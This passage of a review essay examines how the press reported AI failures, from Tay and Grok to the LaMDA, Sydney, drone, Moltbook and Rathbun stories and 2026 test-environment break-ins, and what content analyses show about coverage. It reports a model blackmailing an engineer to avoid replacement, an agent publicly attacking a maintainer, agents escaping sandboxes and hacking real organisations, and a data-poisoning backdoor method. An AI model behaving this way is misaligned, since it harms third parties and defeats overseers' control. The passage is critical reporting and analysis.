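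Neff and Nagy rejected both views because one blamed only people and the other blamed only the machine. They argued that Tay's behaviour came from the software and its users together, which they called "symbiotic agency". They noted that similar code had worked well in China, where Lee reported that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce. The comparison supports their point that the setting matters, but it does not show how much, because the two bots also used different languages and Chinese social networks were less public than Twitter.

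### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, placed the responsibility mainly on the developer. They discussed learning software, which they defined as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Unlike an ordinary program, it keeps changing after release, so its developers know before they release it that they cannot be confident about what it will do. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse," they wrote. In their view, Microsoft might not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to behave in ways it had not predicted.

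They concluded that developers should control what the software learns from at first, test it for longer and with more safeguards than they would an ordinary program, and be open about what they do not know. They also argued that the law should protect the public, perhaps through boards like the ones that review university experiments on people. They thought such a board would probably have objected to Tay.

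Their argument assumes Tay was learning. If nearly all the damage came from a repeating function that someone forgot to remove, Tay was an ordinary program with an ordinary fault, and Microsoft needed better testing more than a new theory of responsibility. Their criticism of the monitoring is sound whether or not Tay was learning. They considered human supervision in the first 24 hours the minimum, and believed it would have kept the offensive tweets from the public. That would have required someone to approve each tweet before Tay posted it. Neff and Nagy put Tay's output at more than 93,000 tweets, which is about 5,800 an hour over 16 hours. If a moderator needed five seconds for each, about eight people working at once could have kept up on average, and Microsoft could certainly have afforded to pay them.

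In the first days, the game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote bluntly that designers had failed if they did not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was kinder to the company. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she argued that nobody should ever hold a bot responsible for what it does, and she was pleased that Microsoft had accepted the responsibility itself. Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, recalled Tay as "one of the catalyzing events" that made the company take AI safety and ethics seriously.

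### How the press explained it

A few reports made it sound as if the machine had turned evil. The Telegraph described an "innocent" robot that "transformed into an evil Hitler-loving" one, in a story quoted on 24 March by Durusau (2016) in *AI Masters Go, Twitter, Not So Much*. Slashdot's *Microsoft's 'Teen Girl' AI Experiment Becomes a 'Neo-Nazi Sex Robot'* described the change as happening "inexplicably". Headlines could also be more sensational than their articles. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) was about how the company could have avoided the problem.

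More often, journalists described trolls corrupting an innocent machine, as in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That report is now in the AI Incident Database, which lists Tay as Incident 6. The BBC's *Tay*, a report on the apology, attributed the bot's views to "nurture, not nature". The tone was frequently mocking. The lesson on Public Radio Tulsa (2016) was that companies that put an AI on the internet should expect trolls. The people and the abuse were real, but this version exaggerated how much Tay had learned and placed too little blame on Microsoft.

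The third explanation, offered from the start, was careless engineering. On 24 March, Walker joked in the magazine Reason that the lesson was either that every AI will inevitably become a Nazi, that teenage girls will, or that Microsoft sometimes does dumb things, and chose the last. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond objected to using the words "AI", "learning" and "smarter" for a program that cut up and reassembled other people's sentences. He listed fixes that others had already suggested, such as a list of forbidden terms or a human moderator.

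In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) analysed 56 stories about Tay from Spanish and English-language news sites and recorded who was held responsible in each. Twitter users were blamed in 40 per cent of the stories and Microsoft in 17 per cent, while 14 per cent described a failure of the learning code. A third of the stories treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. Only 12 per cent presented the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted as the victims. About a fifth repeated lines from a speech by Nadella. The researchers concluded that the coverage had favoured Microsoft's interests.

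Their results count against the idea that the press used Tay mainly to frighten people about AI. In this sample, journalists were more likely to feel sorry for the machine. But the sample runs from April to November 2016, so it misses the first week, when the "evil robot" stories appeared. It is also small, since 14 per cent of its 56 stories is only eight.

### Whether Tay was opaque

"Inexplicably" was the wrong word for most of the tweets that Ottenheimer looked at. Users had told Tay to repeat the text, and anyone who opened the conversations on Twitter could see that instruction in the line above Tay's tweet. Journalists were reporting this within a day of the launch.

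Outsiders could not find out what data Microsoft had used, how it had filtered the data, whether Tay was learning, or what the vulnerability was. This was secrecy in Burrell's sense, and Microsoft could have ended it by publishing a fuller report. Thomas admitted that he had no access to the code and might be mistaken.

The remaining tweets, such as the one about Gervais, may have been opaque in a deeper way. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* argued that even after a post-mortem there remains "a fundamental limit" on how far people can interpret machine learning. That is a fair point about neural networks in general, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it explains anything about Tay.

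Tay was unpredictable, which is easy to confuse with being impossible to explain. A program that only repeats what it hears is easy to explain, but its output is still unpredictable if strangers choose the words. Miller and colleagues were right that Microsoft released something whose behaviour it could not foresee, but that does not mean nobody could understand the behaviour afterwards.

### Grok in July 2025

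Tay did point to a real risk that an AI system can pick up bad behaviour from the text it is given. In a modern chatbot, bad text can enter during training, or each time someone uses it, through the system prompt (standing instructions from the chatbot's maker), the user's message or anything the chatbot looks up.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X (formerly Twitter). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentioned Tay. It also mentioned that in May Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

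xAI blamed the July episode on a software update that had been live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the update had accidentally restored old instructions about how Grok should treat users' posts. As a result, posts on X, including extremist ones, influenced Grok. In the apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

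Musk's own comments differed from xAI's apology. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he complained that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the underlying network. He may have meant a wider problem than the events of 8 July. The two accounts could both be partly true, since an instruction to follow the tone of other posts does more damage in a model that has learned plenty of hateful text. But xAI attributed the fault to a few lines that a person could read and delete, while Musk attributed it to the training, which can't be corrected so simply.

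The publicity about this failure then caused another. xAI found that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web because it did not have one, and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation and the instruction it added, which told the model to rely on its "independent analysis". xAI published the revised system prompt, so outsiders could read at least that part of the system, which they never could with Tay.

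### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate version of the training problem, in which someone corrupts what a system learns from so that it later behaves badly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that adding clean data can make the poison stronger, contrary to the usual assumption that it weakens the poison or at worst makes no difference. Their poisoned examples had little or no effect alone, but created a backdoor after the researchers added similar clean examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

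In one harmless test, a model trained only on the poisoned data never answered in German. With clean data added, it gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the others. None of the training examples contained a German word. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The share of misaligned answers, which went against what people would want from the model, rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when the trigger was present and did not change under a normal prompt.

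The models were small and the researchers had deliberately prepared the data, so the results are not evidence that any public chatbot has such a backdoor. They do show how a common precaution can fail. A company may test a suspicious batch of data separately, find it harmless, mix it with good data and end up with a model that misbehaves. Tay's users could see its faults within hours, but this kind of backdoor would stay hidden until someone happened to use the trigger.

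## Reported AI failures since 2022

Recent frightening stories about AI have had more varied sources than the earlier ones about Facebook's bots and Tay. One came from an engineer who disagreed with his employer, another from an officer's talk at a conference, and several from reports that AI developers published about their own tests. For each story, it helps to compare the headlines with what happened and with any corrections. These stories were chosen because they became famous or because someone found a mistake in them, so they cannot show how typical such coverage is.

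### LaMDA and Bing's "Sydney"

In June 2022 the Washington Post ran an article headlined "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". The engineer, Blake Lemoine, had been testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, used hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning able to feel, and published a transcript in which it wrote that being turned off would be "exactly like death". Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

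The transcript is poor evidence that LaMDA had feelings. Lemoine and a collaborator openly stated that they had joined several sessions into one and edited their own questions. In one question, they told LaMDA they assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A network trained to continue conversations plausibly will usually go along with a premise like that. The writer Janelle Shane demonstrated this a few days later by asking another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, and it replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

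The Washington Post's article needed little correction. Its headline presented the idea that LaMDA had come to life as one engineer's belief, and the text included Google's denial and the views of sceptical experts. But outsiders could not question LaMDA themselves, so most readers could only weigh the engineer's word against his employer's.

In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It told him that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, said that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. The Times published the whole transcript under the headline "I Want to Be Alive". The chatbot wrote those words after Roose asked it to imagine a "shadow self" with hidden desires.

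Columbia Journalism Review included that headline in a list of exaggerated ones. Jenna Burrell, who had distinguished the three forms of opacity, complained to the magazine that reporters were writing as if a tool could think and know things. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies news and AI, called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". A journalist suggested that newsroom style guides ban language that humanises chatbots.

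These critics were right that a chatbot saying it wants to be alive does not show that it has that wish, but the chatbot did misbehave. Microsoft had already acknowledged that long sessions could confuse it, and a day after Roose's column the company limited conversations to five exchanges. Microsoft is unlikely to have restricted its new product so severely over a baseless headline. The headline misled readers about the chatbot's feelings, but the reporting revealed that Microsoft had not tested the product well enough.

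### The drone that killed nobody

The story most like the Facebook panic since then was about a military drone, though this time the mistake began with the source. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. When the operator kept refusing, the drone attacked the operator. After being trained not to do that, it attacked the tower that carried the operator's messages.

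Vice and many other outlets reported this at the start of June, some with "rogue" in the headline. Most made clear that nobody had died, but wrongly said that a simulation had taken place. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its summary, and Vice changed its headline.

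The headlines were false because nothing in the story had happened. The journalists relied on a respectable society's account of what an officer had said, and he should have known the facts, but they were wrong to publish the story before the Air Force had confirmed it.

The thought experiment is a fair warning about badly designed rewards. Suppose the drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and the operator refuses three strikes out of ten. The drone scores 7 with the operator in place and 10 without, so training based only on the score will favour getting rid of the operator. The Facebook bots drifted away from English for the same reason. Hamilton said the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but the headlines reported it as a real event.

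### The blackmail test

In a 2025 test, the Claude Opus 4 model did behave much like the imaginary drone. Its developer, Anthropic, published the result on 22 May in a system card, a document describing how a company has tested a model. The model played an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic had deliberately left it only two options, accepting the replacement or blackmailing the engineer, and in one version of the test it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

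The BBC ran the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch ran one about a model that turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline. The company, the engineer and the affair used for the blackmail were all invented, and no engineer had tried to take the model offline. Both articles explained this further down, so the editors had no factual error to correct. Shorter retellings often left out the invented setting, which is the detail readers most need.

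Researchers have their own complaints about such tests. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, summarise several in *Scheming in the wild*. Experimenters may write the scenario in a way that encourages bad behaviour, or the model may be acting out the part of an evil AI. A test may also show only that a model can do something when prodded, not that it tends to. The three researchers still thought the experiments pointed to something worrying.

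Anthropic could reply that crash tests are artificial too, and that car makers are right to run them. A crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision, but not how often cars collide. The headlines about blackmail read more like reports of accidents than of test results.

### Moltbook

Secret languages returned to the news in early 2026 with Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post and people may only read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer with little supervision. Within days of the site's launch in late January, its agents had apparently founded a religion and were discussing how to communicate without humans understanding them. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.

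People soon proved to be behind many of the posts. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* describes "a huge amount of clearly human activity" in disguise on the site. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimated the human share at 54 per cent. He notes that it is unclear whether those people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI.

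Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, investigated the three most widely shared screenshots of agents on Moltbook discussing private communication. He linked two of them to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI. The third showed a post that did not exist. In 2017, journalists had attributed a sinister motive to gibberish that real bots produced, but on Moltbook people with something to sell supplied the sinister messages as well.

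### Rathbun and its "human controller"

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in every contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping.

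The Guardian mentioned the case that spring in an article about *Scheming in the wild*, a study for which Shaffer Shane and his co-authors had collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems posted on X. The Guardian reported that the research had "unearthed" a case in which Rathbun "tried to shame its human controller", who had blocked it from doing something. A blogger spotted the error, and *Controller Error* quotes the passage in full.

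Shambaugh did not control the agent and had nothing to do with it until it sent him code. The person who ran it came forward anonymously about a week after the attack, and Shambaugh published their explanation. The passage of the study quoted in *Controller Error* distinguishes the two people, saying that the agent had gone beyond the intentions of its "deployer" and harmed "an individual". The case was already public before the study, since *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) had linked to Shambaugh's account on 12 February.

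The mistake matters because it changes who seems to be at fault. An agent turning on its owner raises fears of rebellion, whereas an agent attacking a stranger while its owner is barely watching raises questions about negligence and who should pay for the damage. *Controller Error*, the blog post that makes this argument, was drafted with a chatbot's help and so needs checking, but Shambaugh's own account confirms its main point. The blogger told the Guardian about the mistake but had seen no correction by the time the post went up. The blogger had also nearly accused the Guardian of inventing the connection, because a search of the study for "Rathbun" found nothing, but another chatbot found the case under Shambaugh's name.

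Other outlets repeated the error. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* says the agent shamed "its human controller", and Gadget Review's *AI Obedience Is Crumbling* says it shamed "its user". Gadget Review also reported nearly 700 cases of chatbots "actively scheming against their users". Shaffer Shane and colleagues had counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents, a term they use for behaviour that may only resemble scheming or lead up to it. They define scheming as covert, but an agent that openly ignores an instruction can still count as "scheming-related".

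The study recorded 4.9 times as many incidents in its last month as in its first, while posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold. The rise in incidents therefore probably reflects more than growing interest in the topic. But the number of AI agents was also growing quickly in those months, and more agents would produce more incidents even if each one behaved as well as before.

Journalists on Shambaugh's side also made mistakes. Ars Technica, a technology site, printed quotations attributed to his blog that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never written them, and Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication.

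Nobody has established how far the agent acted alone. Its operator said they had given it almost no guidance and had not seen the attack before it appeared. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent and a person did it all. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their part. This also weakens the study's claim that the agent had exceeded its deployer's intentions, because the deployer is the main source of evidence about those intentions.

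### Agents that left their test environments

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Willison's timeline, the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the models were its own.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had instructed them to do so with the usual safeguards switched off. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident".

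Fortune's headline for an article by Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, was mostly accurate, including the motive of cheating on a test, but Fortune added the word "secretly". The German broadcaster DW went further in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), using the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's statement. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also used the word, but quoted an expert who compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to "do bad things" and finding on Monday that the student had left. "Rogue" is half right, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to hack a real company.

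The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic stressed that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape.

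Anthropic also reported that in all four runs involving one older model, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but did not stop. Another model correctly inferred that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

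The PBS headline *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) matches the company's account almost exactly. Later reports blurred the difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that agents at both companies "broke out of testing environments". That was true of OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open.

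Reports also slightly overstated how far the European Union's response had gone. On 17 October The Next Web reported in a headline that the EU was investigating the two companies. The article, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), attributed this to Euronews but described only requests for information. The European Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. As of 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, and could end in fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The proceedings might also fail, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests like these.

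### What changed after 2017

In 2017 Australian television announced an "artificial intelligence emergency" over two bots haggling about hats. The event was trivial, and the frightening story about it was false. In 2026 computers belonging to outside organisations were broken into, though nobody had intended it. PBS's headline was sober, but it described something far worse than whatever Australian television had in mind. The press can still get such a story wrong, but accurate reporting can now alarm people too.

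The kind of error found in these reports has therefore changed. Few of the 2026 headlines about OpenAI and Anthropic described events that never happened. Their errors were about intentions, as with "rogue" and "secretly", or about the legal status of an inquiry. In the Rathbun case, the Guardian described a real attack but misidentified the victim. Discounting all these reports because the Facebook story was nonsense would have been a bigger mistake than believing every headline about the break-ins.

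The source of the news has also changed. Facebook mentioned its bots' drift in one sentence of a technical paper, and others made it famous. Anthropic itself announced the blackmail result and its three break-ins. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its victim had gone public first. This is awkward for journalists, because often only the developer has the full record, and it has its own reasons for choosing what to publish.

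### Candour or promotion

Critics suspect that AI companies publicise alarming results because danger makes a product sound powerful. One precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, citing fear of misuse. It released the largest version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Others see a political motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened politicians into passing rules that would hold back its rivals.

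Parts of some 2026 statements read like advertising. OpenAI used its account of the break-in to praise its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and to invite security teams to apply for access to them. The account's title presented the break-in as a partnership with the company that OpenAI's models had attacked. Anthropic listed the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all of which favored Anthropic.

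The main reason to see the disclosures as candid is that they caused problems for the companies. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. Instead it invited questions from regulators and disclosed that one of its models had knowingly carried on. OpenAI had less choice because Hugging Face was already investigating, but its admission also brought political trouble. Daily Maverick (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who responded by calling for compulsory safety tests and compulsory disclosure of security incidents.

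The desire to promote a product also can't explain every such disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests other organisations' models, has no model to sell, yet it published its *Incident Report* after agents in one of its own tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. A public body may have other motives, such as showing that its work matters, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the companies' reports as sales talk.

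A company can also be frank about its model's abilities but evasive about its own carelessness, as OpenAI partly was over the summer. In late July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside assessments by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) the same day. Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that some things were still undisclosed.

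An earlier incident came to light in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly ignored instructions in May and taken control of a German website. In late July, OpenAI had written that its review "to date" had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the German case then, or may have considered it less serious.

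A company's motive for reporting a failure is a separate question from whether its report is accurate. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, so the central fact does not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Anthropic's account had less outside support when it appeared, although the company said it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts. For the blackmail scenario, Anthropic later released the code of a follow-up study, so other researchers could run similar tests. Outsiders cannot check how many incidents a company has found and not published. A rule like the one Casar proposed would help with that, and it would also remove much of the publicity value of disclosing incidents, since every developer would have to disclose them.

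## What large samples of news coverage show

Large samples can show what ordinary coverage of AI is like, which famous stories, such as those about LaMDA and Moltbook, cannot. In a content analysis, researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, so they cannot simply pick the worst examples, and then sort the articles by tone, subject or source. But they seldom check the articles against the facts, so a count of frightening headlines cannot by itself show that the coverage is exaggerated.

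### Two opposite complaints

Zachary Lipton, the researcher who criticised the hype about the Facebook bots in The Register, said he had watched that story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap", according to a Guardian essay quoted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*. He complained of an "AI misinformation epidemic", in which journalists misrepresent research to get clicks. Other researchers shared his frustration and worried that, besides exaggerating the dangers, such stories would create unrealistic hopes for the field.

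Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, is more concerned with fear. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she objects to 2023 stories about human extinction, such as a TIME cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". She says that rationalism and effective altruism, two overlapping movements with wealthy donors, promoted these warnings and that journalists seldom told readers so. Readers may well want to know about this funding, but they cannot judge from it whether the warnings are wrong.

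Others think the press is too kind to AI companies. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, argued in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and journalists often take their claims at face value. He accepted that there were plenty of sensational stories about killer robots, but thought they were not typical. He relied partly on his own research.

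### Coverage before ChatGPT

The longest record covers one newspaper, the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million of its articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes or concerns on a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

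Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI in the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that raised this fear more than tripled from its 1980s level. The labels were rough, because a paragraph counted if even one of the three workers marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The famous failures cannot explain the increase, because the data end two months after Tay and a year before the Facebook story. The articles Fast and Horvitz quote are about a 2009 debate among computer scientists and the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in 2015. This fits the earlier evidence from Twitter that experts' warnings mattered more than disasters.

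A 2020 study by Garvey and Maskal, which used software to score the tone of AI news, also found the coverage mostly positive. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) cites it among several studies that challenge the idea of a negative bias.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six outlets in Britain, including the Guardian, the Telegraph and the BBC. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures are better evidence of who set the agenda than of whether journalists believed what they were told, because an article about a new product can still be critical. The researchers' view that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims depends on how they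 interpreted the articles.

*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) looked at how the media portrayed ethical problems with AI. *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), an interview with the researchers by their own university, NC State, said that reporters were doing a good job but could improve. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same findings more critically, describing the coverage as shallow and concentrated on practical implications.

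Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was largely positive about AI and emphasized its economic side. But the tone varies with the subject. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that news about AI in medical diagnosis was far more positive than news about AI in general. *An acceptance divergence?*, a study of European news about self-driving cars, found that negative sentiment was the most common in every group of articles, including those about markets and business.

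### Coverage after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks.

The best evidence of an alarmist press comes from British headlines in the same period. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. They classed 37 per cent as warnings of "impending danger" and only 13 per cent as reports of something useful or beneficial. The danger headlines appeared outside the tabloids too, making up 47 per cent of those in the Times, compared with half of the Daily Star's and 29 per cent of the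 Daily Mail's.

Another 11 per cent were about failures that had already happened or ways to misuse AI, so warnings of future harm were more than three times as common. But the danger theme was broad. It included "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", which is about employment, and a report that the head of OpenAI had warned American senators of "significant harm". The second headline was alarming, but it reported a real warning. Roe and Perkins also studied only headlines, which are often more dramatic than the articles below them.

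Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure something closer to the fear of opacity. They built an "AI anxiety" index to detect headlines that presented AI as a kind of alien, "autonomous, opaque, and independent of humans", and applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers. After ChatGPT's launch, the index fell by 7 per cent in the national newspapers and rose by 61 per cent in the regional ones.

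The jump in the regional newspapers' average score comes partly from a change in the mix of newspapers. La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest score of the ten, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before the launch but only about a third of those after it. The average would therefore have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style. The index is also a poor measure of opacity. It combines features such as questions, pronouns, references to the future and sentences with AI as the subject, none of which shows whether a headline described AI as impossible to understand.

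The studies published in 2025 and 2026 do not agree about the tone of recent coverage:

- Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, scored 22,230 articles from ten technology outlets, including Wired and The Verge. The tone was generally positive from 2006 to July 2024, though both positive and negative sentiment increased after 2022.
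- Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis, covered 14,752 American articles. Their tone became slightly more negative, while their language about the future became more hopeful.
- *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world. Most were neutral, but negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and about 24 per cent of those in richer countries were negative.
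- Zhou and colleagues examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Paluch used a program that counts positive and negative words, which could mark down the headline "AI helps doctors kill cancer cells" for the words "kill" and "cancer". Jain and Ranganathan used a neural network that takes account of context, but its makers had trained it on tweets. Both methods measure the mood of the text, which may differ from its attitude to AI. For example, a sad article about fraud victims could score as negative even if an AI system had recovered their money.

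People also find it hard to judge the tone of news coverage. Sanguinetti and Palomo doubted that anyone could say whether the headline "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" was positive or negative. The workers who rated the New York Times paragraphs as optimistic or pessimistic agreed 70 per cent of the time. The choice of search words can also distort a trend. Paluch collected only articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", and so missed any that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

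### Which complaint the figures support

Before ChatGPT, coverage of AI was usually positive, and in Britain much of it followed industry announcements. These findings mostly support the complaint that journalists repeated companies' promises. Technology sites and health coverage remained positive after 2022. The complaint that coverage was alarmist is most convincing for British headlines in the first five months of 2023. Even around that time, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in the ten newspapers that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, although negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent after ChatGPT's launch and positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent.

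The complaints that coverage is frightening and that it is led by industry can both be true of the same article, because companies have said frightening things about AI as well as flattering ones. An example is a newspaper story whose headline repeats a warning of catastrophe from the head of an AI company. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of ChatGPT tended to follow what companies said the technology would do.

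Studies find that most coverage is positive, but Weiss-Blatt makes the good point that people may not read most of it. She reports that a Guardian journalist said an article on the worst that AI could do attracted five times as many readers as one on the best. Suppose one article in five is alarming and each alarming article gets five times as many readers as any other. Alarming articles would then account for five of every nine readings, or 56 per cent. One pair of articles cannot show that this ratio is typical, but content analyses miss any difference in readership because they count each article once.

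The samples whose dates are known all end by December 2024, so they cannot show whether the press exaggerated the break-ins of 2026 or whether such events have changed the tone of ordinary coverage.

### Which dangers the press reports

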